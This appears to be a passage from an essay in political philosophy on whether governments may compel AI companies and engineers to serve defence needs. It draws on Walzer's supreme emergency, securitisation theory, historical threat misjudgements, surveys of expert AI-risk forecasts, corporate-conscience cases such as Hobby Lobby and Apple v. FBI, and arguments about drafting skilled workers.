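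Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He is answering calls for nationalisation and for public stakes in AI companies, which he thinks rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He expects officials to end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, harming innovation and free speech. His argument is strongest against permanent control. A priority order that lapses after six months leaves the company free to choose its own research, though an order to retrain a model comes closer to what he fears.

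The obvious reply is that a company strong enough to check a government may be strong enough to dominate it. Hayek denied that even Henry Ford could coerce people, but Ford did not control something they needed and could get nowhere else, such as the only spring in a desert. Thierer would rather address concerns about AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. These can restrain a company without making it work for the state, so fear of private power is a better reason for regulation than for compulsion. But they would not give the army a weapon it lacked, so they will not satisfy a defender of compulsion who fears a foreign rival.

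Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute paper, that the DPA is already used for much more than wartime production. He describes it as a general tool of presidential economic intervention, which both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". This is not evidence that presidents have been commandeering companies, because a subsidy compels nobody. But the power to issue priority orders depends on the same definition, so a president who can stretch it to justify subsidies can also stretch it to justify compulsory orders.

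## Who decides that a threat is existential

Most views on compulsion depend on a judgement about danger. Rawls would allow a draft to defend liberty, and even Friedman made an exception for a major war. The government that wants the power is usually the one that decides whether such a danger exists. Governments have misjudged this in both directions, fearing weapons that did not exist and failing to detect real ones.

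### Walzer's supreme emergency

The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill, who used it in 1939 when he wanted the British navy to violate Norway's neutrality and cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thought Churchill was exaggerating but kept the idea. He defined a supreme emergency as a danger that is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". A likely military defeat is not enough, because defeat may mean only a lost province, a heavy indemnity or embarrassed leaders. Walzer's standard for horror was Nazism. He thought that a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation could also qualify, though he said so "not without hesitation and worry".

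Late in 1940, Britain told its bomber crews to aim at the centres of German cities. They could hardly have hit anything smaller. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer argued that killing civilians in this way was a crime, but that British leaders could justifiably commit it while a Nazi victory seemed close and they had no other way to attack Germany. By July 1942, Churchill was saying that the Russian and American armies had opened "other possibilities". The bombing still grew, and most of the civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed.

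Walzer was writing about killing innocent people in war, so his argument does not directly apply to compelled service. A year of directed work is a far lighter burden than death, and a much smaller danger might justify it. Unlike a child in Hamburg, the engineer is a citizen who shares in the defence and can vote against the government. But a government that invokes supreme emergency should accept Walzer's conditions. He allowed the bombing only when no other means were available, a condition that a government cannot meet if it has not yet asked for volunteers. He also insisted that the victims kept their full rights even when leaders overrode them, which suggests that the government would owe the engineer something afterwards, even if it had been right to compel her.

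Churchill believed that the Norwegians would be among Hitler's next victims and should therefore make sacrifices for Britain's war. Walzer agreed that they had good reason to, but denied that the British could make that judgement for them. Neutrals may be "morally blind, or obtuse, or selfish", he wrote, but nobody may force them to fight a danger they do not recognise.

An engineer who doubts her government's warnings may feel much like a Norwegian in 1940, but unlike the Norwegian, she belongs to the political community that is judging the threat. A democracy can tax her for a war she thinks unnecessary, and it can presumably bind her to its view of a threat too. She still needs a real chance to dispute that view, through her representatives or in court, and secret evidence makes that difficult.

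### Statman's and Coady's objections

The philosopher Daniel Statman doubts that the prospect of a greater evil explains the supreme emergency exemption at all. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, illustrates the difficulty with a small, decent country that a large, evil one is about to exterminate. The small country can save itself only by using weapons of mass destruction, which would kill more innocent people than they saved. Most people who accept the exemption would let the country use them, so they cannot be judging by the number of deaths alone.

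Statman thought self-defence was a better explanation, since a victim may kill ten attackers to save himself. But the evil country's street cleaners and children are not attacking anybody, so he concluded that the exemption has no moral basis. Benbaji replied that killing people because one thinks they have no moral worth is worse than other killing, so preventing it can matter more than it would if only the number of deaths counted.

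Even if Benbaji is right about war, self-defence gives a government no right to compel its own engineers, because they pose no threat to anyone. Anyone who argues for compelling them has to show that they owe a share of the defence, and a supreme emergency alone does not establish that.

The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects that Walzer treats two kinds of survival as one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he points out that a massacre ends people's lives, while a foreign occupation may only change how they live. Occupied peoples have lost important freedoms and still coped, and sometimes even flourished. Coady doubts that avoiding such an outcome could justify slaughtering innocents. His distinction matters for compulsion too, because officials who speak of "survival" may be invoking the horror of extinction when the threat is a loss of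 self-government. That loss would be terrible and might well justify a year of directed work, but officials should not give it the same weight as the end of humanity, which is a greater loss.

Coady also thinks Walzer favours states. Walzer lets a statesman act on the best advice he can get, even though he may turn out to be wrong. According to *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* (Bertram, 2005), Coady complained that Walzer allows no such leeway to groups without a state, and concluded that attacks on civilians are always wrong, whoever makes them. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's doctrine as consistent and "tightly cabined". Still, Coady's demand for equal treatment seems fair in milder cases. If a government may act on an uncertain forecast about a rival, it can't dismiss a company's warning about the technology just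 because it is also uncertain.

Coady also thinks that a leader's plea of necessity "should ring hollow" unless the leader tries to change the circumstances that forced them to act. If a defence ministry ran short of AI specialists in one crisis and trained none before the next, its case for compulsion would be weaker the second time.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how leaders win acceptance for emergency measures, a process they call securitisation. A leader declares that something valuable, such as the nation, faces an existential threat and that normal procedures are too slow to save it. If the audience accepts this, the leader can break rules that would otherwise bind him. If it does not, he has made only a "securitising move". Buzan, Wæver and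 de Wilde generally prefer to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can bargain and disagree.

The Defense Production Act does not require an existential threat, so a president can issue a priority order without persuading anyone that one exists. The president may still say that national survival is at stake, to discourage a company from going to court or to embarrass its staff.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde studied how threats gain acceptance and left aside whether the threats were real. The political theorist Rita Floyd argues in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that securitisation is just only if a real existential threat exists and the thing under threat deserves protection. Leaders must sincerely intend to protect it, expect to do more good than harm, and have a better chance of success than they would with less harmful alternatives. The measures must fit the threat, do as little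 harm as possible and respect basic human rights, and leaders must end them when the danger has passed.

Floyd's *The Duty to Secure* (2024) sets a higher bar for requiring such measures than for permitting them, because leaders may sometimes act before they have exhausted gentler options but are obliged to act only as a last resort. Under her theory, a government can therefore also be wrong to do nothing about a real danger.

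Floyd's requirement that the threat be real is attractive but hard to apply before officials have to act. They may act on good evidence and learn years later that the danger was imaginary. Walzer offers a more practical standard. A leader must study the case closely, take the best advice and look for alternatives, and his fear must not be "hysterical or self-serving". It seems reasonable to judge officials by Walzer's standard when they act, and to use Floyd's to decide whether they should continue.

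### The German bomb that did not exist

In 1939 physicists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months before, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. Many of the scientists who pressed President Franklin Roosevelt to act were refugees from Europe. Walzer stresses that they sought out the work because they understood what a Nazi victory would mean.

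By 1942 the German army had concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the German project stayed small. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos, whose chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

Walzer writes that this discovery ended the scientists' supreme emergency but not the programme. Albert Einstein, who had signed the famous letter to Roosevelt, later said he "would never have lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail. The United States used the bomb against Japan, which Walzer thought had never posed a comparable threat.

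Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he had joined only because he thought an Allied bomb might deter Hitler from using one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, he asked to leave and did so on Christmas Eve. Some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, or hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that most were not troubled by moral scruples.

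The original alarm was reasonable, but the government failed to reconsider its decision when the evidence changed. Rotblat could reconsider his own part and leave because he was a volunteer. A law directing physicists to Los Alamos until the end of the war would have made his departure an offence, even though his reason for being there had disappeared.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies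 had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number in operation was probably about four.

The mistake arose partly because politicians read the estimate as a forecast. The agencies had described only what Soviet industry could build if its leaders made missiles a priority. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new American missiles, tended to give higher figures than the Army and the Navy. Secret photographs from U-2 spy planes made President Dwight Eisenhower sceptical, but he could not publish them to reassure voters.

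The United States responded to the false alarm over a missile gap mainly by spending money, not by forcing people to work. But an official who wanted to direct engineers to missile factories in 1958 could have quoted a sincere estimate that was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. It would help if an agency that gains nothing from the programme made the estimate, and if legislators also saw the dissenting figures, in closed session if necessary.

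Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether a society's enemies could also invoke supreme emergency. If they can, an American programme that begins as a defence against China could alarm Chinese officials and give them a sincere reason to compel their own engineers.

### When the danger was real

Intelligence agencies have also underestimated threats. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and the agency repeated its forecast on 20 September, three weeks later. A government that waited for its experts to call the danger imminent before acting would have acted too late.

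British preparations against air attack in the 1930s show what a justified alarm can achieve. Early in 1935, more than four years before the war, British scientists demonstrated that radio waves could detect an aircraft. The government paid for a chain of radar stations, which helped the Royal Air Force win the Battle of Britain in 1940. Planners in the late 1930s greatly overestimated the deaths from bombing, expecting about 600,000 in the first two months, when it killed around 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. But the German air force was a real threat, and because the government acted early, it could rely on willing scientists. Other states that act early may also be able to do without compulsion.

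### Weighing an uncertain threat against the risk of abuse

These mistakes suggest a simple rule for deciding under uncertainty. Compulsion is worth considering only if

p·q·L > C + a·A

where p is the chance that the threat is real and q is the added chance that compulsion averts it, compared with what the government could do without compulsion. L is the loss if the threat comes true. On the other side, C is the certain cost of compulsion, including the burden on the people compelled, a is the chance that officials abuse the power, and A is the harm if they do.

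Suppose L is 1,000, C is 3 and A is 300 (these numbers are invented). A small change in any of the probabilities can reverse the answer.

| Assumption | p | q | a | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 9 | Passes |
| Abuse slightly more likely | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 10 | 12 | Fails |
| Threat slightly less likely | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 8 | 9 | Fails |
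| Compulsion adds half as much | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 9 | Fails |

Nobody can tell a 2 per cent chance of abuse from a 3 per cent chance, so the rule is more useful for finding out what an argument depends on than for reaching a verdict. For example, under the rule a grave threat does not justify compulsion if volunteers could deal with it nearly as well, because q would then be close to zero. If a rushed project made the technology more dangerous, q could be negative.

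The rule also gives supporters of compulsion a reason to want safeguards. If an expiry date and independent courts reduced the harm of abuse from 300 to 200, the harm counted against the order in the second row would fall to 9, and the order would pass.

Someone who believes in strong rights will object that the rule lets a large gain for millions outweigh a severe burden on a few. That is a good reason not to treat the rule as sufficient. An order that fails the rule is hard to defend, but one that meets it must still be fair to the engineers and leave room for conscience.

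If the end of a nation, or of humanity, counts as an infinite loss L, the expected benefit is infinite whenever p and q are above zero, however small they are. A one-in-a-billion chance of averting the threat would then justify a lifetime of forced labour for every engineer in the country. The same reasoning would justify contradictory orders, since forcing a company to build an AI system and forcing it to stop might each have some tiny chance of saving the world. Walzer came close to treating the loss as infinite when he called the consequences of a Nazi victory "beyond calculation".

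Walzer avoided this result by requiring imminence and a lack of alternatives, whatever the size of the evil. Using a very large finite loss reduces the problem but does not remove it. If L were a million and the other numbers kept their starting values, the order would pass even with a one in 20,000 chance that the threat was real. A permanent dictatorship might also be an existential loss, in which case A would have to rise with L. If officials count the worst outcome of doing nothing, they must also count the worst outcome of giving themselves more power.

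### How far experts disagree about AI

Choosing p is especially difficult for AI because informed people give very different answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

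In a forecasting tournament in 2022, specialists in AI risk gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about world events, gave 0.38 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later brought together people worried about AI and sceptics for weeks of discussion. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that neither group moved much. The worried group ended with a median of about 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with about 0.1 per cent.

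These figures predate the AI models at issue in 2026, so they are better evidence of disagreement among experts than of what each group would say now. The political proposals of late 2026, from bans on superintelligence to Thierer's reliance on markets, differ just as widely. The surveys also concern the threat from the technology itself, not the likelihood that a rival will use AI to conquer a country. A government would need to know that likelihood before forcing a company to build weapons.

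At the starting point, the rule gives an expected benefit of 40 using the worried group's forecast of 20 per cent and 0.2 using the sceptics' 0.1 per cent, against a cost of 9. An official could therefore justify or reject an order by choosing which experts to invite. It would be safer for the legislature to hear both groups and ask which orders would make sense over most of the range of forecasts.

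A reporting order might pass even for someone who put the threat at 1 per cent. Suppose it has a certain cost of 0.05, a 2 per cent chance of abuse and a harm from abuse of 5, so that its expected cost is 0.15. It would pass if the information raised the chance of averting a catastrophe by two percentage points. With the threat at 1 per cent, the heavier order would fail even with no chance of abuse, because its expected benefit would be 2 and its certain cost 3.

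## Whether companies have a moral claim to refuse

Even if the threat is real and the legislature has weighed the forecasts honestly, a company might refuse to help, and its executives might say the order violates the company's values. It is not obvious that a company can have values of the kind that would give it a moral claim to refuse. Unlike an engineer, who loses a year of her life to such an order, a corporation has no life to lose, and its owners can dissolve it by filing papers.

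The order may also wrong the company's shareholders, staff or customers. Shareholders lose money, and staff may think the work they have to do is wrong. Customers who trusted the product may lose their privacy or a service they rely on, although nobody has ordered them to do anything. Whether the company has a complaint of its own depends on what a company is.

### Three accounts of the corporation

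In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), the political theorist Ciepley argues that corporations owe their existence to the state. Government grants them legal personhood, which lets them own property and sue in their own name, and gives their managers authority over the people inside them. Ciepley calls corporations "franchise governments" and thinks that treating them as associations of private owners gives them "rights they ought not have". Ciepley's later essay, *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, adds that corporations, not human capitalists, own most of the means of production. A shareholder in a car company does not own its factory, so a government order to the factory takes nothing he legally owns, though it may lower the value of his shares.

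This account weakens a company's claim to its profits and property, but it does not entitle the state to demand whatever it likes in return for a charter. Most newspapers and universities are corporations too, and few people would let a government dictate what they publish or teach because it had registered them. Ciepley himself puts corporations in a separate category, neither public nor private, with its own rules. A company that accepted those rules when it was founded can reasonably complain if the government later adds a duty to build weapons.

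On a second account, companies are agents. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can hold beliefs and commitments that differ from those of its members. Suppose a company accepts a military contract only if the system is reliable and the intended use is lawful, and its three directors must decide whether to accept one.

| | Reliable? | Lawful? | Accept the contract? |
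|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors would refuse. But if the board votes on each condition and follows its own policy, it must accept, because for each condition, a majority thinks it is met. The company then has a position that most of its directors reject. List and Pettit think that an organisation that can form judgements in this way and act on them can be held responsible for what it does.

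That gives a company some reason to refuse. It would be odd to blame a manufacturer for making a weapon while denying that it could ever have had grounds to refuse. But List and Pettit do not conclude that companies deserve the same rights as people. They hold that something is good or bad only if it is good or bad for individuals, so overriding a company's commitment does not harm the company the way overriding an engineer's conscience harms her.

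The third account holds that a company's only claims are those of the people behind it, so anyone who speaks of its conscience has to say whose conscience they mean.

### Hobby Lobby and its critics

The US Supreme Court relied on something like the third account in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014). Hobby Lobby was a chain of about 500 craft shops with more than 13,000 employees, owned by the Greens, an evangelical Christian family. Federal rules required its health insurance to cover twenty methods of contraception. The Greens objected to four of them because they believed these could destroy an embryo. The company could have faced penalties of about $475 million a year for leaving those four out.

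The Court ruled for Hobby Lobby by five votes to four under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a 1993 statute. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a corporation is simply a form of organisation that people use to achieve their ends, and that the law gives it rights to protect those people. He added that the government had another way to provide the contraceptives, because it already had insurers cover them separately for the employees of religious charities.

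Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that people who incorporate a business separate themselves from it and escape personal responsibility for its debts. She asked why that separation should hold only when it suits the people in control. She added that the employees of an ordinary business, unlike the members of a church, do not usually share one religion. Her second point seems more serious, because the Greens followed their own conscience in deciding what insurance would cover for thousands of other people.

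The *Hobby Lobby* ruling would not help most technology companies. The statute protects only religious exercise, and Alito thought it unlikely that the unrelated shareholders of a large public company would agree to run it on shared religious beliefs. His reasoning also depended partly on the government having another way to achieve its aim. If only one company made an adequate version of a weapon the army needed, the government would have no alternative, so a moral claim modelled on the ruling would be weakest when the government most wanted to override it.

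The three accounts give a company's "conscience" different weight. On Ciepley's account, it is a business policy, which the state may override fairly freely. On List and Pettit's, it can be a real commitment, but it has no value apart from people. On the third, it comes only from the consciences of actual people, and it may turn out that none of them holds the objection. The third account seems most accurate about who can be wronged. List and Pettit explain why a written, settled commitment is better evidence of conscience than a chief executive's speech.

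### Drafting industry along with men

In the summer of 1940, after the fall of France, Congress debated the country's first peacetime draft. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, had argued since the 1920s that the next war should conscript wealth as well as soldiers. Senators Richard Russell and John Overton took up the idea and proposed letting the government take over factories whose owners refused defence work. Their supporters argued that if the country could take young men from their homes, it could also take a plant from its owner. Opponents feared that the president would use the power to socialise industry.

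A version of the proposal became section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940. It let the president place compulsory orders with manufacturers and take over a plant if its owner refused to fill one at a price the government considered reasonable. The owner would receive fair compensation but could also go to prison for up to three years.

In *Lichter*, the Supreme Court later made the same comparison with soldiers. But section 9 let the government seize factories while leaving their workers free to resign, so the law gave the owners' objections less weight than those of their staff.

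The most famous seizure, of the mail-order company and shop chain Montgomery Ward, had little to do with making weapons. The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused a War Labor Board order to extend a union contract, and in April 1944 President Roosevelt had the company's Chicago premises seized. Avery would not leave his office, and two soldiers carried him out of the building in front of photographers.

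Avery said he was defending a principle by opposing the board's policy, which required union members to stay in the union for the life of the contract. Some of his staff may have agreed with him, but the union won when they voted in May, and the government returned the property. Treating Avery's view as the conscience of Montgomery Ward would have misrepresented most of the people who voted.

The government seized more of the company's premises that December. A federal judge ruled in January 1945 that the law did not cover a retailer, and an appeals court reversed him in June. The government returned the property before the Supreme Court could rule, so the question was never settled there.

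The American atomic bomb project secured the help of DuPont, the chemical company, through persuasion. In late 1942 the project's head, General Leslie Groves, asked DuPont to build and operate the plants that would make plutonium. The company was reluctant because it had no experience of nuclear physics, its engineers doubted that the process would work, and a Senate inquiry in the 1930s had helped give it a reputation as a "merchant of death" for its profits from the First World War. Groves stressed the project's importance and the danger that Germany was ahead. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he recalled that the directors approved the work without turning over the secret papers that lay face down in front of them.

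DuPont asked for terms that would answer its critics. The government would cover its costs, protect it against liability and pay it a one-dollar fee. DuPont would take no patents and leave the business after the war, and it left in 1946. Groves wrote that government auditors later asked for 33 cents of the fee back because the work had ended early.

DuPont's choice was not completely free, because the government could have used its power under section 9. Still, the company's cooperation was probably worth more than obedience. Its engineers insisted on room for about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists' design required. When the first large reactor unexpectedly shut itself down in September 1944, the extra tubes allowed it to run. An official could have ordered DuPont to build the reactor as drawn, but would not have known to order the extra tubes.

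DuPont agreed to build the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, but very few of the tens of thousands of people who built it knew what it was for. On the third account, the workers' own consent mattered, and nobody had asked most of them for it.

### What the FBI asked Apple to write

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with the police. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone, and the county, which owned it, agreed to a search. But the phone was locked and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the auto-erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses by computer.

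The U.S. Justice Department's 2016 filing, *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel*, called the order against Apple modest. The software would carry the phone's unique identifier so that it would run on no other phone, and it could stay at Apple's headquarters. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten of its roughly 100,000 employees two to four weeks, and the government offered to pay. Government lawyers also denied that forced programming was new, citing a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1980, in which a telephone company had to program twelve computers to trace calls.

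Apple (2016) answered that the All Writs Act did not give courts this power and that the decision belonged to Congress. It compared the order to forcing someone to perform a contract for personal services, which courts have long refused to do, particularly when the work requires skill and judgement. For example, a singer who breaks her contract may have to pay damages, but a court will not order her to sing. Apple also said that the government's theory had no limit, since a court that could order this software could also order software to track or eavesdrop on users. The company had argued in an earlier filing that making it write code would violate its freedom of speech, according to the ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software*.

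The comparison with the singer works only for Apple's engineers, because the rule about personal services protects people from something close to servitude, and a corporation cannot be a servant in that sense. The engineers could have resigned, but they could fairly have objected that the order made their jobs depend on doing something they thought wrong.

The New York case concerned a drug dealer, Jun Feng, whose older iPhone Apple already knew how to unlock. On 29 February, Orenstein (2016) refused to make the company unlock it in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*. The All Writs Act allows only orders "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Orenstein held that an order did not meet that test if it gave the government a power Congress had considered and not adopted.

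He would have refused even if the Act had applied. The government relied on a 1977 decision that made the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled. That company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, it owned the lines the suspects used, and it used the same recording devices in its own business. Apple was a private firm, Feng owned his phone, and Apple sold its customers protection against this kind of access.

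Orenstein also refused to measure the burden on Apple only in money. He had asked the government whether a court could make a drug company supply chemicals for executions if the company objected on grounds of conscience. The government replied that it would depend on the facts, which Orenstein took as a sign that its theory had no principled limit. Apple had helped unlock phones at least 70 times before, but he saw no reason to doubt that its new objection was sincere. He described the freedom at stake as belonging to citizens "acting as individuals or through the organizations they create", which summarizes the third account.

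Orenstein went further than *Hobby Lobby* in one respect, by giving weight to a secular objection from an enormous public company. But he was interpreting a statute with no provision on making companies build things, and he expressly left legislators to decide whether the government should have such a power. His opinion is therefore little help to a company facing an order that Congress has clearly authorised.

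No higher court ruled on either dispute. In late March the FBI said that an outside party had helped it open Farook's phone, less than three weeks after government lawyers had written that "Apple alone can remove those barriers". In April the government also dropped the New York case, because somebody had supplied Feng's passcode. In both cases, the government's claim that it needed Apple's help had been wrong, or had become wrong within weeks. Orenstein had already noticed that in another case in the same district the government claimed to have technology that could get past an iPhone's passcode.

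### Making something and handing it over

Many people feel that being forced to build something is worse than being forced to give up something that already exists. Building takes people's time and judgement, makes the result their own work, and can create a new danger. Apple feared that criminals and foreign governments would want the new software as soon as it existed. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that Apple already guarded its source code and its signing key, the secret code that proves software comes from Apple, and could guard the new software too.

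But a company may lose far more by handing something over. In a footnote, the government's lawyers suggested that if Apple did not want to write the software, it could give the FBI its source code and signing key instead, which would have required less work from Apple's programmers. The government had not asked for the code and key because it thought Apple would find that request "less palatable", and elsewhere in the same brief it called them "the keys to the kingdom".

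The footnote cited Lavabit, an email company that a court had ordered to surrender its encryption key in 2013. The order didn't require Lavabit to build anything, but its owner still chose to close the business because the key could have exposed all of his customers, not only the one the FBI was investigating.

An AI company would face a similar choice. Copying its model's weights onto a government computer would take its staff far less work than retraining the model, but officials could then retrain it however they wished, without the company's say. An order to build something is usually worse for the staff, while an order to hand something over may be worse for customers and may break promises the company has made to them. A government that needed one or the other could let the company choose, as the footnote more or less did. It should still consider whether it can keep the weights safe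 from theft, because a stolen model could harm other people even if the company had agreed to hand it over.

### What strengthens or weakens a claim

Ownership matters most on the third account. A family that owns its company outright can say that an order makes them act against their beliefs. The shareholders of a listed company include pension funds and people who do not know they own the shares, so they can hardly hold a common moral belief. In such a company the staff may have the better claim, especially if they joined because of limits the company had published. A staff ballot would be some evidence of what they think, and so would a commitment written into the company's charter before any official asked for help. A limit that first appears during a negotiation may only be a bargaining position.

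A company's size can weaken its claim to refuse. The government argued that Apple's "size, technology, and ubiquity" made it like a telephone company, and a large firm can spare ten engineers more easily than a small one. Size can also give a firm power over other people's survival. Kunce and Kania, in *Organizing Power*, describe how Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, a private American satellite network, and how reports of limits on the service in September 2022 showed that one company could affect the course of a battle. A firm in that position has a weaker claim to withdraw without warning. The fair remedy seems to be a duty like a utility's, agreed in advance, to keep serving the customers who depend on it, which is narrower than a duty to build whatever the army asks for.

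A company has a weaker moral claim to refuse if it took public money that came with conditions. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, an American agency that paid for research can in some circumstances require the owner of the resulting patent to license it to others. A company that accepted the money on those terms cannot complain when the agency enforces them. Benefits that everyone receives do not weaken the claim in the same way. In the New York case, the government argued that Apple had profited from American law and infrastructure, and so could not call it a burden to be seen helping the government. Orenstein answered that the same argument would condemn any citizen's dissent, since every citizen enjoys those benefits.

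A company's warning about its own product is more believable when the company loses money by giving it. Anthropic lost a military contract by refusing. The government pointed out that Apple's objection also served its marketing, but that does not make the objection false.

A company's warning about its technology justifies refusing only the uses that the warning covers. If a company says its model is too unreliable to choose targets, it has a reason to keep the model out of autonomous weapons, but not to stop an army from using it for payroll. If a company says its technology could endanger humanity but keeps building and selling more powerful versions, it cannot easily use that warning to argue that the government should leave it alone. The company may be right about the danger, but that would give the government a reason to restrict all of its work.

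## Whether engineers may be drafted for their skills

An engineer can object to being drafted on her own behalf, because the order takes her time and may put her work to a use she thinks wrong. But Britain and the United States demanded far more of the millions of young men they conscripted in the two world wars, many of whom died. Many people who accept those drafts would still hesitate to make a forty-year-old engineer work in a government laboratory under threat of prison. Their hesitation is puzzling, because two years of compulsory programming is a much smaller demand than risking death in a war.

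In a skills draft, the government could conscript specialists into the armed forces and post them to technical work, or it could leave them as civilians and order them into particular jobs, which is known as direction of labour. An engineer might do the same work either way, but the law treats the two very differently.

### How a specialist differs from a soldier

Programming is less dangerous than military service, so a skills draft would be easier to justify than ordinary conscription if danger were all that mattered. Anyone who accepts conscription but rejects a skills draft needs a reason other than danger.

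Ordinary conscription falls on a whole age group. Everyone is twenty at some time, so a draft of twenty-year-olds can treat people alike over their lives, even if it takes only some of them. A draft of AI specialists cannot do this because too few people have the skills. But this does not show that drafting them is always wrong, since a country that needs surgeons cannot choose them by lottery from people without surgical training.

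Another objection is that a conscript serves the state, while a directed engineer might work for a private company and enrich its shareholders. This seems stronger than the objection about age groups, but a government can largely meet it by taxing away the extra profit or putting the work in a public laboratory.

Some people object to a skills draft because research needs willing researchers, and a reluctant one can hold back unnoticed. That may be true of invention, but much of the work in an emergency would be testing systems and repairing networks, which colleagues can check. The objection also concerns whether a skills draft would work, not whether it would wrong anyone.

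The last difference is that a weapon might not exist without a particular engineer, while the loss of one rifleman hardly affects an army of a million. This gives the government more reason to compel her and gives her more reason to refuse. A soldier can refuse to fire when he sees a crowd of civilians in front of him. The engineer finishes her work before anyone picks a target, so she can only refuse before she knows the target. It would be fair to allow her a wider exemption for conscience than soldiers usually get.

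### What philosophers say about compelled skilled work

Philosophers have argued about compelled skilled work mostly with doctors in mind. G. A. Cohen imagined a woman who could be a doctor or a gardener. At equal pay she would rather garden, though as a doctor she would help many badly off people and still enjoy her life more than most. She would practise medicine only for more than double the ordinary salary. Cohen thought she would be wrong to hold out for the money, but that the state may not force her to be a doctor. On his view, an engineer could have a duty to help defend her country even though nobody may force her to do it.

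Cohen rejected what he called "Stalinist forcing" because officials would have to gather and act on intrusive information about which jobs people prefer. In *Freedom of occupational choice*, Otsuka (2008) argues that this does not explain why forcing talented people into jobs is wrong while taxing them is acceptable. The case of the engineers suggests that he is right, because a government could find them from their published papers and job titles without asking which jobs they prefer, and drafting them would trouble people just as much.

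In *Productive Justice* (2012), the philosopher Lucas Stanczyk argued that three common beliefs cannot all be true. The first is that people do nothing unjust whichever legal job they choose. The second is that the state may not assign jobs, except to protect basic liberties. The third is that justice also requires a society to provide things beyond basic liberties, such as medical care. If no doctor will move to a poor region, the first two beliefs imply that no doctor has acted unjustly and that the state may not send one. But under the third, patients there still lack care that justice requires.

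In his dissertation, *From Each*, Stanczyk (2012) gives up the second belief and denies that "a just state may never assign urgent jobs". He would let governments require newly trained doctors to work for a time in regions that lack them, in exchange for free training, and let poor countries temporarily stop them from emigrating. He requires that the burdens be fairly distributed.

Someone can defend a skills draft without going as far as Stanczyk. Berkey (2026) writes in an encyclopedia article, also titled *Productive Justice*, that the belief Stanczyk rejects already makes an exception for conscription and other national service that protects basic liberties from external threats. A liberal who accepts this exception has no objection in principle to assigning an engineer to stop a foreign conquest, but can still object to how officials chose her or argue that they did not need her.

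Stanczyk points out that poor countries cannot match the salaries doctors earn abroad, but this applies less well to a rich country's engineers. Berkey gives a better reason not to rely on pay, which is that perhaps no amount of money would persuade enough people.

Stanczyk says compulsory service leaves people free to choose their work, because anyone who dislikes the requirement can enter another profession. This does not help an engineer who trained before the law existed. Berkey also sees a practical problem. Suppose a country needs 1,000 new doctors a year, and a two-year service requirement puts off so many students that it trains only 800. To make up the shortage by force, it would have to conscript people into medical school. A law drafting AI engineers would meet Hayek's demand for predictability if it were announced years ahead, but students would then have time to avoid the field.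 A sudden order would catch everyone who already has the skill, at the expense of predictability.

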